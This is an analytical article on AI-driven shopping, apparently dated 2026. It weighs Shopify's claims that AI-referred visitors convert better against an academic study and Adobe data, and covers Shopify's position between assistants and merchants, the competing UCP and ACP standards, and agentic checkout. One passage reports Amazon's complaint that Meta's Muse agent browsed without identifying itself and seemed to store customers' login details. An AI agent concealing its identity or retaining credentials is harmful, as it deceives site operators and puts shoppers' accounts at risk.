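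A rough calculation suggests that AI accounted for very little of the weekend's increase in sales, although BetaKit wrote that Shopify and its merchants "have AI to thank" for it. The consulting firm Bain, which Ehsan cites, estimates that agentic purchases make up 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If 0.2% also held for Shopify's $18.1 billion weekend, AI would have brought in about $36 million. If AI sales had reached 6.6 times the previous year's level, as AI orders did, they would have risen by roughly $31 million, from about $5.5 million. That is less than 1% of the $3.4 billion increase in total sales. Bain may define agentic purchases more narrowly than Shopify defines AI orders, but even if AI's share on Shopify were ten times Bain's estimate, AI would account for about 9% of the increase.

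## Whether shoppers sent by AI buy more

AI assistants still send Shopify's merchants few visitors, so the case for the channel depends heavily on how often those visitors buy and how much they spend. According to Shopify's figures for 2026, they buy more often than visitors from search and spend more per order. The first large academic study of the subject, whose data end in the summer of 2025, found that visitors from AI assistants bought slightly less often.

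Walmart's trial compared two places to pay. Here nearly all the shoppers pay on the merchant's own website, but they got there in different ways.

### Shopify's comparison with organic search

Kyle Risley's May post for Shopify compares visits that began on a product page in the first quarter of 2026. Visits from AI assistants led to an order 49% more often than visits from organic search, and the average order was 14% larger. If 100 visits from search produced two $100 orders, 100 visits from AI would produce about three $114 orders, or roughly $340 in sales instead of $200.

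AI visits converted better in 23 of 25 merchant categories, by an average of 56% across those 23. This average slightly overstates the typical advantage because it leaves out the two categories where AI wasn't ahead. The lead across so many categories makes it less likely that AI visits convert better only because assistants send people to the kinds of shops where everyone buys readily.

Risley attributes the gap to "journey compression". Someone using a search engine may run three to five searches, look at eight to twelve pages on several sites and come back days later to buy. An assistant can fit most of that research into one conversation, so shoppers have often made up their minds by the time they click. The landing page data fit this explanation, with about 55% of AI visits beginning on a product page, compared with 20% of visits from organic search.

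That difference is a good reason to compare only visits that began on a product page. A person who lands on the page for the yellow pannier is closer to buying something than one who lands on the shop's guide to winter cycling. If Risley had compared all visits, AI might have looked better only because its links lead to product pages more often.

However, the restriction leaves out 45% of AI visits and 80% of search visits, and including them could change the result. In the following example, each source sends 10,000 visits, split between landing pages in the proportions Shopify reports. The conversion rates are hypothetical, with AI visits converting 50% better than search visits on product pages and equally well elsewhere.

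| Where the visit began | Organic search | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | 2,000 visits at 2% = 40 orders | 5,500 visits at 3% = 165 orders |
| Any other page | 8,000 visits at 4% = 320 orders | 4,500 visits at 4% = 180 orders |
| All visits | 360 orders (3.6%) | 345 orders (3.45%) |

In this example, visitors sent by AI convert better than search visitors on product pages and equally well on other pages, but slightly worse overall, because more of them land on product pages, which have lower conversion rates. Other pages can convert better because many people who land on a shop's home page have typed its name into Google, and some of them are regular customers about to reorder. If the other pages converted at 1% instead of 4%, AI would bring in 210 orders against 120 from search, or 75% more. Risley gives no conversion rate for all visits, so Shopify's result is compatible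 with AI visitors converting either better or worse overall.

The restriction also doesn't make the shoppers alike. Two people who land on the same pannier's page may differ in income, device and how long they have been looking. People who use AI assistants may also ask about more expensive goods, which could account for the larger orders.

Shopify has since reported a wider gap. Finkelstein told investors that in the third quarter, AI channels sent shoppers to product pages at three times the rate of organic search, and that shoppers from AI channels converted 64% more often, according to Digital Commerce 360. He didn't say whether the 64% covers only visits that began on a product page, so part of the rise from 49% may come from a change in what Shopify counted.

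Shopify hasn't published how many visits, orders or merchants these comparisons include, as Search Engine Land noted of the second-quarter data. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap, because even a tiny share of Shopify's quarterly orders is a large number. The missing numbers matter more for the 25 categories, some of which may have had few AI orders. They would also help show whether a few large shops dominate the result.

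### A study of 973 websites

Kaiser and Schulze's *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (*Marketing Science*, 2026) covers 973 websites from August 2024 to July 2025. The sites took in about $20 billion in that period. Visitors from ChatGPT made roughly 50,000 purchases, compared with 164 million through other channels. The data came from the companies' own Google Analytics accounts through Grips Intelligence, a market research firm. Kaiser disclosed working for the firm and wrote that it had no role in the study's design or conclusions.

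Earlier figures often came from much smaller samples. Kaiser and Schulze cite Seer Interactive's figures from a single website, where the conversion rate was 15.9% for ChatGPT and 1.8% for organic search.

For their main results, Kaiser and Schulze used the last six months of data and grouped each website's visits by week, device and channel. Their statistical model accounts for consistent differences between websites, devices and months, so ChatGPT doesn't look better merely because it sends many people to shops where visitors from every channel buy readily.

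With those controls, a visit from organic search was about 13% more likely to end in a purchase than a visit from ChatGPT. A visit from an affiliate link, which earns the linking website a commission on sales, was 86% more likely. Only visits from paid social media ads were less likely to end in a purchase than visits from ChatGPT, by 53%. Orders from organic search were $1.83 larger on average than orders from ChatGPT, but that difference could be due to chance.

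The 13% gap between ChatGPT and organic search is less certain than the rest of the ranking. Kaiser and Schulze repeated the analysis in 12 other ways, such as leaving out data points with few visits or using only the last three months. In five of them, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and in a sixth, ChatGPT visits converted better, though not significantly. Overall, ChatGPT visits seem to have converted about as well as organic search visits or a little worse, and clearly worse than visits from email or paid search.

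A year after ChatGPT began linking to shops, it supplied less than 0.2% of the websites' traffic and sent about one visit for every 200 from Google's organic search.

ChatGPT's conversion rate was rising, however. Kaiser and Schulze give totals for the last three months, the last six and the whole year, and subtracting one from another gives a rough rate for each part of the year:

| Period | ChatGPT visits ending in an order | All visits ending in an order |
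|---|---|---|
| Late July 2024 to early February 2025 | 0.76% | 1.60% |
| Early February to late April 2025 | 0.89% | 1.51% |
| Late April to early August 2025 | 1.14% | 1.57% |

These rates are not adjusted for the factors the model controls for, and the last period covers 20 fewer websites. Still, the conversion rate for ChatGPT visits rose from less than half the average to nearly three quarters of it, while the average hardly changed.

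### Why the two results differ

Shopify's comparison begins five months after the study's data end. Adobe, whose software measures traffic to US retailers' websites, provides the best evidence that the date matters. In March 2025, visits from AI were 38% less likely than other visits to end in a purchase, but in March 2026 they were 42% more likely, according to PYMNTS's *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT*.

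Between February and late April 2025, ChatGPT visits to the 973 websites converted about 41% less often than the average visit. Adobe's starting figure, from a separate set of websites, was nearly the same that spring, so the later reversal probably happened on sites like those in the study too.

The 38% figure warrants some caution, because Kaiser and Schulze cite a March 2025 Adobe report that put the gap at only 9%. Either the gap changed sharply from month to month or Adobe changed its method. With either figure, AI visits went from worse than average to better than average within about a year.

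Adobe's later figures include the 2026 holiday season. The September figures come from Sugue (2026), *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*, and the figures for Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, come from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value, so the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

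| Date | Conversion of AI visits, against other visits | Revenue per visit | Implied order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% better | 35% higher | About 15% higher |
| March 2026 | 42% better | 37% higher | About 4% lower |
| September 2026 | 90% better | 83% higher | About 4% lower |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% better | 103% higher | About 18% higher |

The lead in conversion rate for shoppers sent by AI grew a great deal between the two Cyber Mondays. It was smaller on Cyber Monday 2026 than in September, perhaps because almost everybody who visits a shop that day intends to buy something. Order value showed no such trend, as AI orders were larger than others on both Cyber Mondays but slightly smaller in the two ordinary months. Shopify's finding that AI shoppers spend more per order is therefore less well supported than its finding that they buy more often.

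Adobe's 42% is close to Shopify's 49% but can't confirm its size, because the two companies use different baselines. Shopify compares AI traffic with organic search, while Adobe compares it with all other traffic, including social media, email and paid search. If those channels still rank as they did in 2025, including social media makes AI's advantage look larger, and including email makes it look smaller.

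The date may not explain the whole difference. Kaiser and Schulze used four models to project ChatGPT's conversion rate, and in three of them it approached organic search's rate within 12 months but didn't reach it. If AI was 49% ahead by early 2026, either it improved much faster than those three models projected, or some of the lead comes from how Shopify made the comparison.

Landing pages could explain part of the difference. The study includes visits to every kind of page, and the earlier example shows that AI traffic can lead by 50% on product pages and still trail overall. But Adobe found a reversal without restricting its figures to product pages, so landing pages aren't the full explanation either.

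The websites in the study were also larger, averaging about $21 million a year in sales, far more than a typical small Shopify shop. A well-known retailer gets many search visits from people who typed its name, and those people are likely to buy. A little-known bag shop in Vermont gets fewer of them, so its ChatGPT visitors can more easily buy at a higher rate than its search visitors. The study offers some support for this, because ChatGPT was further behind among the quarter of websites with the most transactions than in the full sample.

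Before any adjustment, the average ChatGPT order in the study's main data was worth about $137, compared with $124 for all orders. That advantage disappeared when the model accounted for differences between websites, probably because ChatGPT sent more of its visitors to shops that sell expensive things. Shopify's 14% could have the same cause. Its conversion figure could be too high or too low, since the study's adjustments made ChatGPT's conversion look better. Shopify could check by comparing AI and search visits within each store.

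Both sources found that visitors from AI converted better than visitors from search when the products were complicated. In the second quarter, Shopify's AI visitors converted at about twice the rate of search visitors in categories where people compare specifications and compatibility, Search Engine Land reported. A year earlier, Kaiser and Schulze had found that ChatGPT visits converted better than organic search visits on websites for complex purchases, such as vehicles and industrial equipment, although they converted worse overall. The academic finding is limited because a "conversion" on an industrial supplier's website may be a different sort of transaction from one in a clothes shop. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an assistant can save someone hours of checking which tire fits which motorcycle but is less useful to someone buying plain white socks.

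Adobe's data also suggest that these shoppers may not have finished deciding by the time they click. On Cyber Monday 2026, visitors sent by AI spent 94% more time browsing than others and viewed 47% more pages. Perhaps they were checking what the assistant had told them, or looking for a second item.

Salesforce's figures are less useful here because they compare AI with social media, which is a very weak baseline. In Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*, shoppers from AI-powered search converted nine times more often than shoppers from social media. Caila Schwartz, who runs Salesforce's consumer research, took this as a sign of a "highly motivated buyer", according to Retail TouchPoints' *Record-Breaking Results* (2026). But in the academic study, ChatGPT did much better than paid social even when it did worse than every other channel.

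*The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), The Agile Brand Guide's republication of Salesforce's findings, reports that sales in the 2026 season grew 69% faster at brands with their own AI shopping agents than at "traditional retailers". The equivalent figure for 2025 was 59%, based on growth of 6.2% compared with 3.9%. These figures compare companies rather than visits, and they concern retailers' own agents, not ChatGPT. Companies that build such agents may also have been growing faster anyway.

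### Does Shopify's product data double conversion?

Shopify's second-quarter data showed that AI-referred shoppers converted at twice the rate when the assistant used Shopify Catalog instead of data scraped from web pages or another company's product feed. According to EcomCrew, Finkelstein said that AI search based on the Catalog also converted about 80% better than organic search.

Together, the two ratios imply that if 100 visits from organic search bring in 2 orders, 100 Catalog-based AI visits bring in 3.6 and 100 other AI visits bring in 1.8. Without the Catalog, then, AI visits would lead to slightly fewer orders than search visits, or about the same number once we allow for rounding. Either Shopify's data are responsible for AI's whole advantage, or the two groups of AI visits differ in some other way.

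Good data could help. ZURB recounts Finkelstein's example of a buyer who wants the best car seat that fits three across in a sedan. A keyword search would mostly match "car seat", whereas an AI agent can search by the seat's dimensions, the type of vehicle and the number of seats together. Current prices and stock levels should help too.

But the people who click may also want different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT which pannier to buy will probably see product cards with prices, and these can draw on the Catalog. Someone who asks how to keep a laptop dry on a bike may get a written answer with an ordinary link to the bag shop's website. The first person is much closer to buying, so the two kinds of visit would convert at different rates even if ChatGPT had equally good data for both.

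The products and merchants probably also differ between visits with and without Catalog data. Visits without it may disproportionately involve products that didn't qualify for the Catalog or assistants that don't use it.

Shopify also reports that nearly three quarters of AI-attributed purchases were outside its 100 most popular categories. Someone looking for an obscure part has few places to buy it and may be more likely to order from the first shop that has it. If the Catalog is especially good at finding such products, they explain some of its high conversion. Merchants who sell them would still benefit, but a T-shirt shop couldn't expect the same doubling from better data. Shopify has not given the equivalent share for organic search, so it's hard to tell how unusual three quarters is.

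A conversion rate covers only people who have already clicked, and a product that ChatGPT never recommends gets no visits from ChatGPT. The gap in conversion rates is therefore not evidence that the quality of product data determines whether assistants recommend a product, although EcomCrew called it the clearest evidence yet.

Shopify could test the claim by withholding Catalog data for randomly chosen products from assistants for a month, so that the assistants have to rely on the shops' web pages. It would need to compare orders per product as well as orders per visit, since better data might bring more visits and also make each visit more likely to end in an order. Until Shopify publishes a test like this, the doubling is a difference between two groups of visits, and merchants can't tell how much of it they would gain by improving their data.

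### Would the merchants have got these orders anyway?

An order is additional if the merchant wouldn't have received it without the assistant. A high conversion rate can't show that orders are additional. Suppose the woman in Oregon used Google, opened five bag shops and bought the Vermont pannier. The five shops together would have five visits and one order, a conversion rate of 20%. If she instead compared the bags in ChatGPT, opened only the Vermont shop and bought the same pannier, there would be one visit and one order. The conversion rate would be 100%, but the shops would have sold the same number of bags.

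If Risley is right about journey compression, some of Shopify's 49% comes from shoppers browsing in the assistant instead of on shops' own sites, where shops used to count that browsing as visits without a purchase.

Shopify's figures on new buyers are more relevant. Search Engine Land reported that AI brought in about 1.3 times as many first-time customers as organic search in the second quarter. This presumably refers to the share of buyers who were new, since search sends far more visitors. If 50 of every 100 buyers from search were new to the shop, about 65 of every 100 from AI would be. New customers are valuable to a small shop, particularly if they might return without going through ChatGPT.

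But shops might have gained some of these new customers without AI. The woman in Oregon had never heard of the bag shop, but she might have found it through Google the same evening. Regular customers also have less reason to ask an assistant, because they can type the shop's address or follow a link in its newsletter. This alone would raise the share of new buyers among shoppers who use an assistant.

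Whether ChatGPT increases sales also depends on whose sales we count. If it sends a shopper to a Vermont shop when she would otherwise have bought from a bag shop in Maine that also uses Shopify, the Vermont shop gains an order but Shopify doesn't.

Shopify's executives note that organic search grew by 12% in the second quarter while AI visits tripled. Mikhail Parakhin concluded that "the pie itself got bigger", and Finkelstein called AI a complement to search, not a substitute, according to Nova Analytics (2026). The growth in search counts against the fear that AI is causing search traffic to shrink. It doesn't show that all AI visits are additional, because nobody knows how fast search would have grown without them.

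Visits from AI can replace visits from search even when both are growing. Suppose a group of shops had 1,000 visits from search and 30 from AI a year ago, and now has 1,120 and 90. If search would otherwise have reached 1,150, then 30 of the 60 extra AI visits replaced search visits. The 12% rise in search visits may also include new shops, since the same-store rise in the first quarter was only about 5%.

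Last-click attribution, the usual way of crediting orders, adds to the difficulty. It credits an order to the last link the shopper followed before buying, so Google gets the credit if the woman finds the pannier in ChatGPT and returns later through a search. Kaiser and Schulze warn that their method understates ChatGPT's contribution for this reason. But it can also overstate that contribution. If she had first seen the pannier in the shop's own advertisement and then asked ChatGPT whether it was any good, ChatGPT would get the credit even though she had discovered the pannier through the advertisement.

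Kaiser and Schulze suggest experiments on individual websites. Shopify could run a larger one by switching off the ChatGPT channel for a random half of a group of willing merchants and comparing the two halves' orders from all sources. This would show what the channel is worth to an individual merchant, but it would overstate the value to Shopify, because ChatGPT would send some of the lost customers to other Shopify shops. ChatGPT could also still link to the shops in its written answers, so the test would measure the effect of Agentic Storefronts, not of ChatGPT as a whole.

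Testing whether Shopify's merchants gain orders as a group would require OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could hide Shopify merchants' product cards from ChatGPT users in randomly chosen cities for a month, and Shopify could count every order shipped to each city, whether or not the buyer came from ChatGPT. Suppose shoppers placed 1,006,000 orders in the cities with the cards, 10,000 of them credited to the cards, and 1,000,000 in a matched group of cities without them. Then 6,000 of the 10,000 orders would be additional, and Shopify's merchants would have received the other 4,000 anyway.

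The test would need to be about that large. Even if every shopper acted independently, two groups expected to place a million orders each would commonly differ by about 1,400 orders by chance, so a gap of 6,000 would stand out. With a tenth as many orders, the gap would be 600 and the chance variation about 450, so the result would be hard to interpret. Cities also differ for reasons other than chance, so the analysis would have to compare each city's sales with its own earlier sales.

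A shop that gets two ChatGPT orders a week can't tell from its own records whether those customers would have bought anyway. This mattered little in March, when the new arrangement cost the shop nothing. It matters more now that merchants can advertise in ChatGPT, because the owner of the bag shop could end up paying to reach a customer who was already going to buy.

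## Whether Shopify can keep its place between AI assistants and merchants

Suppose 100 merchants want to sell through five AI assistants. If each merchant connects directly to each assistant, there are 500 connections to build and maintain. If they all go through Shopify, each merchant and each assistant needs only one, or 105 in total. Adding a sixth assistant takes another 100 direct connections, or one through Shopify.

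This saving makes Shopify useful to both sides. An assistant can show products from millions of shops without dealing with any of them, and the Vermont bag shop can appear in several assistants without hiring a programmer. According to Dolphin Research, Harley Finkelstein told investors in May that OpenAI and Microsoft were already using Shopify Catalog to find products.

But how far an intermediary reduces the number of connections depends on how many assistants there are. With 100 merchants and one assistant, connecting directly takes 100 connections, and using an intermediary takes 101. If nearly everybody shopped through ChatGPT, Shopify could still offer tidy product data and a working checkout, but it would hardly reduce the number of connections. Shopify therefore gains from competition among assistants. Digital Commerce 360 reported that, by its third-quarter results in November 2026,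 Shopify had extended its partnerships to Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet and xAI's Grok Bot.

The saving also matters less to a very large retailer. Walmart can manage to build five connections itself, so bypassing Shopify mostly suits big companies.

### Ways around Shopify

Walmart had planned to bring its Sparky assistant into ChatGPT, and it launched its own ChatGPT app in March. By October it was also a partner for Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its user. But dealing with assistants directly brings its own problems. Walmart wanted orders from Muse, but its website was blocking the agent with a button that asks visitors to prove they are human, according to a TechCrunch report that McSaveney cites. A Walmart spokesperson said the blocks were unintentional.

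Walmart doesn't run its online shop on Shopify, so its app costs Shopify little. Shopify faces a greater risk if large brands on its platform build apps too, because larger businesses account for most of its GMV. Even then, a brand's app could show products in ChatGPT and send the order to the brand's Shopify checkout. In that case, Shopify would no longer help shoppers find the product but would keep its fee for processing the payment.

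The Information reported in March that Shopify did not plan to build its own ChatGPT app. In October, Shopify launched something broader, Shop MCP, which lets any compatible AI agent search the Catalog and prepare an order. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools.

Retailers such as Target can also send their product data to ChatGPT through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), either directly or through Salesforce or Stripe. Those two companies compete with Shopify more directly than any retailer's app does because, like Shopify, they reduce the number of connections a merchant has to build. Stripe was also connected to Meta's agent before Shopify. Ehsan reported that when Muse launched in September, Stripe's payment service, Link, handled the checkout, while Shopify's Shop Pay was only planned.

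In March, Forrester saw Amazon as the likely winner. Amazon and OpenAI had announced a partnership on February 27 that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. Two weeks later, Amazon began accepting product feeds for Shop Direct, which shows its customers goods that Amazon doesn't sell and links to the merchants' websites. Amazon can also buy some of those goods on the customer's behalf. Forrester imagined Instant Checkout returning as an Amazon "buy" button inside ChatGPT, with merchants feeling they had to send Amazon their data. Amazon would then be connecting merchants to ChatGPT, as Shopify does.

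Amazon had a reason to want this. In Forrester's February survey, 71% of US online adults had used Google to search for products in the past month, compared with 54% for Amazon, and ChatGPT now ranked third. Amazon had been ahead of Google a few years earlier.

Forrester offered these outcomes as possibilities, and events since haven't favored them. Its post assumed that Shopify's partnership with OpenAI appeared to be over, but the two companies launched their new arrangement on March 24. Amazon has also kept blocking other companies' agents from buying in its shop since OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet. Still, Amazon's investment gives it more reason than most retailers to reach an agreement with OpenAI.

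### Two standards

A shared technical standard can save as many connections as an intermediary. If all 100 merchants and five assistants follow the same protocol, each company implements it once, which again makes 105 implementations, and they don't need Shopify to connect them. Shopify nevertheless worked with Google to write such a standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP).

Shopify can do this because most small merchants couldn't implement a protocol on their own. *UCP Tech Council expands*, a post that promotes the store-checking service UCPChecker, reports that Shopify moved all its stores to a large new version of UCP within four days in April. The bag shop's owner would not have had to do anything. UCP also gives Shopify a say in the rules, which it would not have if assistants and merchants settled on a standard written by OpenAI and Stripe.

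| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | OpenAI and Stripe | Google and Shopify |
| Introduced | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Scope | Checkout at first, and finding products since March 2026 | Finding products, filling a basket, checkout and what follows a purchase |
| Adoption | ChatGPT; Target, Sephora, Best Buy, Wayfair and others send product data | About 20 retailers and platforms by May 2026, including Google and Shopify |

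The adoption figures can't be compared directly. The 20 participants Finkelstein mentioned on the May call include Shopify, which by itself can add a huge number of stores by updating its software. As with Agentic Storefronts, counting a store doesn't show that its owner chose to take part.

UCP also covered less in practice that spring than its stated scope. The UCPChecker post, which draws on minutes of the protocol's meetings, quotes a description of returns as an "incredibly complicated domain" and says an extension for them was still under review. Only 3 of 4,024 stores declared support for identity linking, which lets a store recognize the customer an agent is acting for. Without it, according to the post, an agent could fill a basket but had to send the customer to an ordinary checkout page to pay.

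On April 24, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined UCP's Tech Council, which steers the standard. The founding members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon was noticeably absent when Google introduced UCP in January, and Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* (2026) suggests that joining may signal a change in its strategy.

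Membership requires little of these companies. Council members review proposed changes, maintain the protocol and promote its adoption, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol's press release (2026). The release mentions no duty to use UCP in a member's own shop or assistant, or to admit other members' agents. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026) noted that some of the newcomers had previously held conflicting positions on how open agentic shopping should be. Amazon and Meta joined the council on the same day, but five months later Amazon blocked Muse.

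The new members didn't take control from the founders either. The UCPChecker post lists 16 council seats, four each for Google and Shopify and one for each of the other eight companies. The council votes on changes to the standard, and seats rotate every six months. If every seat has one vote, Google and Shopify together had half the votes in April, enough to block any change that needed a majority but not enough to pass one without other votes.

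Joining UCP did not mean leaving ACP. Stripe helped write ACP, and Target and Wayfair send product data to ChatGPT through it. The press release describes the industry as converging on UCP as "the single open standard", and Digital Commerce 360 quoted Finkelstein as saying on the May call that "essentially the entire industry" was coming together around it. Both claims overstate the agreement, because OpenAI was not among the ten members. Even if every other assistant adopted UCP, OpenAI would still decide how ChatGPT treats Shopify's merchants.

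### What ChatGPT shows and what it charges

OpenAI can change how ChatGPT ranks merchants without asking Shopify. For example, having Instant Checkout enabled once helped a merchant's position, but no longer can. eCommerce Fastlane's *Shopify MCP In 2026* describes AI agents as a channel merchants mostly can't control, and says recommendations depend on a shop's product data, policies and reviews. Shopify can help a merchant present these well, but it can't promise that merchant a place in the answer.

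Shopify merchants can now pay to promote their products in ChatGPT. A shop that ChatGPT rarely recommends has the most reason to buy an advertisement, so OpenAI could earn more by recommending shops less often for free. There is no evidence that it does this, and selling advertisements needn't corrupt unpaid results, since search engines have long shown both. But a merchant would have trouble detecting it. The motorcycle parts store, for example, couldn't find out why it had vanished from ChatGPT's shopping results.

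Shopify may face the same temptation on a smaller scale. Its software ranks the products that an agent receives when it searches the Catalog. In June, Shopify told developers that promoted placements could eventually earn them revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. If that happens, a merchant might pay for both a better position in Shopify's ranking and an advertisement in the assistant.

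OpenAI currently takes no share of these sales, but its old 4% fee suggests how much it might charge later. That fee was more than Shopify earns on average from all its services, which was about 3.1% of order value in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's figures.

Whether OpenAI could bring back such a fee depends on how much merchants need ChatGPT. A shop owner who gets 1% of orders through it could refuse and lose little, while one who gets 30% would probably pay. OpenAI would also lose something if Shopify withdrew the Catalog, because Shopify reports that shoppers are half as likely to buy when the assistant relies on other data. But merchants would bear most of that loss, since OpenAI currently earns nothing when a shopper buys on a merchant's store, and it could still read the shops' public web pages.

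Shopify's bargaining position is comfortable now partly because so few orders come from AI. If the growth Shopify hopes for in AI shopping came through ChatGPT, Shopify would find it harder to refuse OpenAI's demands. Growth spread across ChatGPT, Gemini, Muse and others would be much safer for Shopify.

### Purchases by agents

According to Finkelstein, shoppers began experimenting with delegated purchases in the third quarter of 2026, though these were still few. Meta's Muse attracted the most attention. On September 21, the day Amazon began blocking Muse, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that Muse would be able to check out with Shop Pay on every Shopify store. Amazon complained that Meta had given it no warning, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it seemed to be storing customers' login details. In *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout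 to Muse AI*, Albu (2026) saw a broader divide between companies that let outside agents into their checkouts and those that try to keep them out.

The two companies' businesses help explain the difference. Amazon already has shoppers and its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so an outside agent could come between it and its customers. Shopify's merchants mostly need somebody to send them customers, which an agent might do.

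Muse probably played little part in the experiments Finkelstein described, at least through Shop Pay. The quarter ended on September 30, and on October 1 *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) still described the Shopify purchases as upcoming. Reuters had also reported reliability and privacy problems in Meta's internal tests, which led Ehsan to doubt the timetable.

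Shop Pay lets an agent buy something without learning the shopper's card number. Suppose the woman in Oregon has saved her card with Shop Pay and connects an agent to her account with Shop, Shopify's shopping app. The agent finds the pannier, puts it in a basket and shows her the total. She approves the amount and the payment method, Shopify charges the saved card, and the bag shop receives an order. McSaveney reports that when the agent works in her browser, it also can't change the contents of the order at checkout or enter a new card, and she has to complete any extra security check from her bank herself.

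Shop MCP opened this system to any compatible agent on October 13, without a separate agreement between Shopify and each developer, according to Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents*. It also works at shops that don't use Shopify, which gives Shopify a place between AI agents and merchants that aren't its customers. At those shops, the shopper approves the purchase in the Shop app, and the agent receives the details of a single-use card, rather than the shopper's own, to enter at the retailer's checkout.

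The agent still receives a good deal of information about the shopper. According to a help page for Shop, a connected agent can see details including the shopper's name, email address, phone number, default delivery address and order information. If the shopper lets it make purchases, it also receives the spending limit they have authorized. Shopify says the order information is for tracking, returns and reordering. But an agent could also use the record of a pannier bought in November to suggest a rain cover in the spring, from any shop.

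### What remains of the merchant's storefront

When an agent does the shopping, the merchant loses the chance to offer a rain cover and, Ehsan argues, the record of what the shopper looked at. It also becomes harder to tell which advertisement or recommendation led to the order. This weakens Shopify's argument for a checkout on the merchant's own store.

Shopify says AI agents, like shoppers, can use a merchant's storefront. Its *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) describes three ways for an agent to reach a shop. An agent can communicate directly with the shop's computer systems, embed part of the shop, such as the checkout, in its own interface, or work with the shopper in a browser on the merchant's website. Shopify supports all three but considers the third, which it calls co-browsing, particularly important because it lets merchants keep their brand and their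 relationships with customers.

To make co-browsing practical, Shopify gives agents a set of named actions, such as searching the shop or placing the order, so they don't have to work out from a screenshot which button to press. In Shopify's own test, an agent using these tools took 10.3 seconds per checkout, compared with 27.4 seconds for one that operated the page as a person would, and cost 58% less. The agent with the tools succeeded in all 60 attempts, and the other succeeded in 56. The speed gain is convincing, but the difference in reliability could be luck. If the two methods were equally reliable, all four failures would still come from the same method about one time in eight.

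Co-browsing protects the merchant's brand only if the shopper is watching. According to Shopify's post, the agent may do most of the work in the background until it needs the shopper's attention. The bag shop's page would still load, and a panel might still offer the rain cover for $12, but only the agent would see it. McSaveney warns that newsletter pop-ups and similar interruptions designed for people may now stop an agent from finishing the order. Merchants who remove them to help agents will also lose some chances to sell to human visitors.

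Shopify has also weakened its own case for sending shoppers to the merchant's site. In May, Finkelstein presented this path to investors as a sign of how much the merchant's storefront matters. When Shopify later introduced Shop MCP, it said that customers sent to merchants' websites to pay had often dropped out during checkout, EconoTimes reported. It was describing its earlier process for developers who used the Catalog, not ChatGPT in particular, but purchases from ChatGPT follow the same path.

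Shop MCP may show shoppers little of a merchant's storefront. EconoTimes reports that checkout opens at the merchant's store, while Radar Digital says shoppers can pay without leaving the assistant. Both could be true if the assistant displays the merchant's checkout in its own window, but a shopper who pays that way sees little of the shop beyond a form with its name on it. Shopify's developer documentation also describes a Universal Cart, which lets agents collect items from any merchant in one cart and makes each shop's own pages even less necessary.

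How much a merchant loses will probably depend on what it sells. Someone reordering protein powder doesn't need to see the shop again, so an agent could place the order for her. The woman in Oregon might want to see photographs of the pannier and read the returns policy before spending $80 at a shop she has never heard of. If people hand over routine purchases first, agents will start with the orders for which the storefront mattered least.

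Shopify has less to lose than the merchants, because even an order placed without browsing needs a price, a stock level, a delivery option and a payment. Shopify's management has told investors that purchases by agents carry no new fees or separate pricing. Ehsan points out that this covered Shopify's own services, not the arrangement with Meta, whose terms were undisclosed in September. Merchants therefore couldn't tell whether an order from Muse would cost them the same as one from someone who visited the shop.
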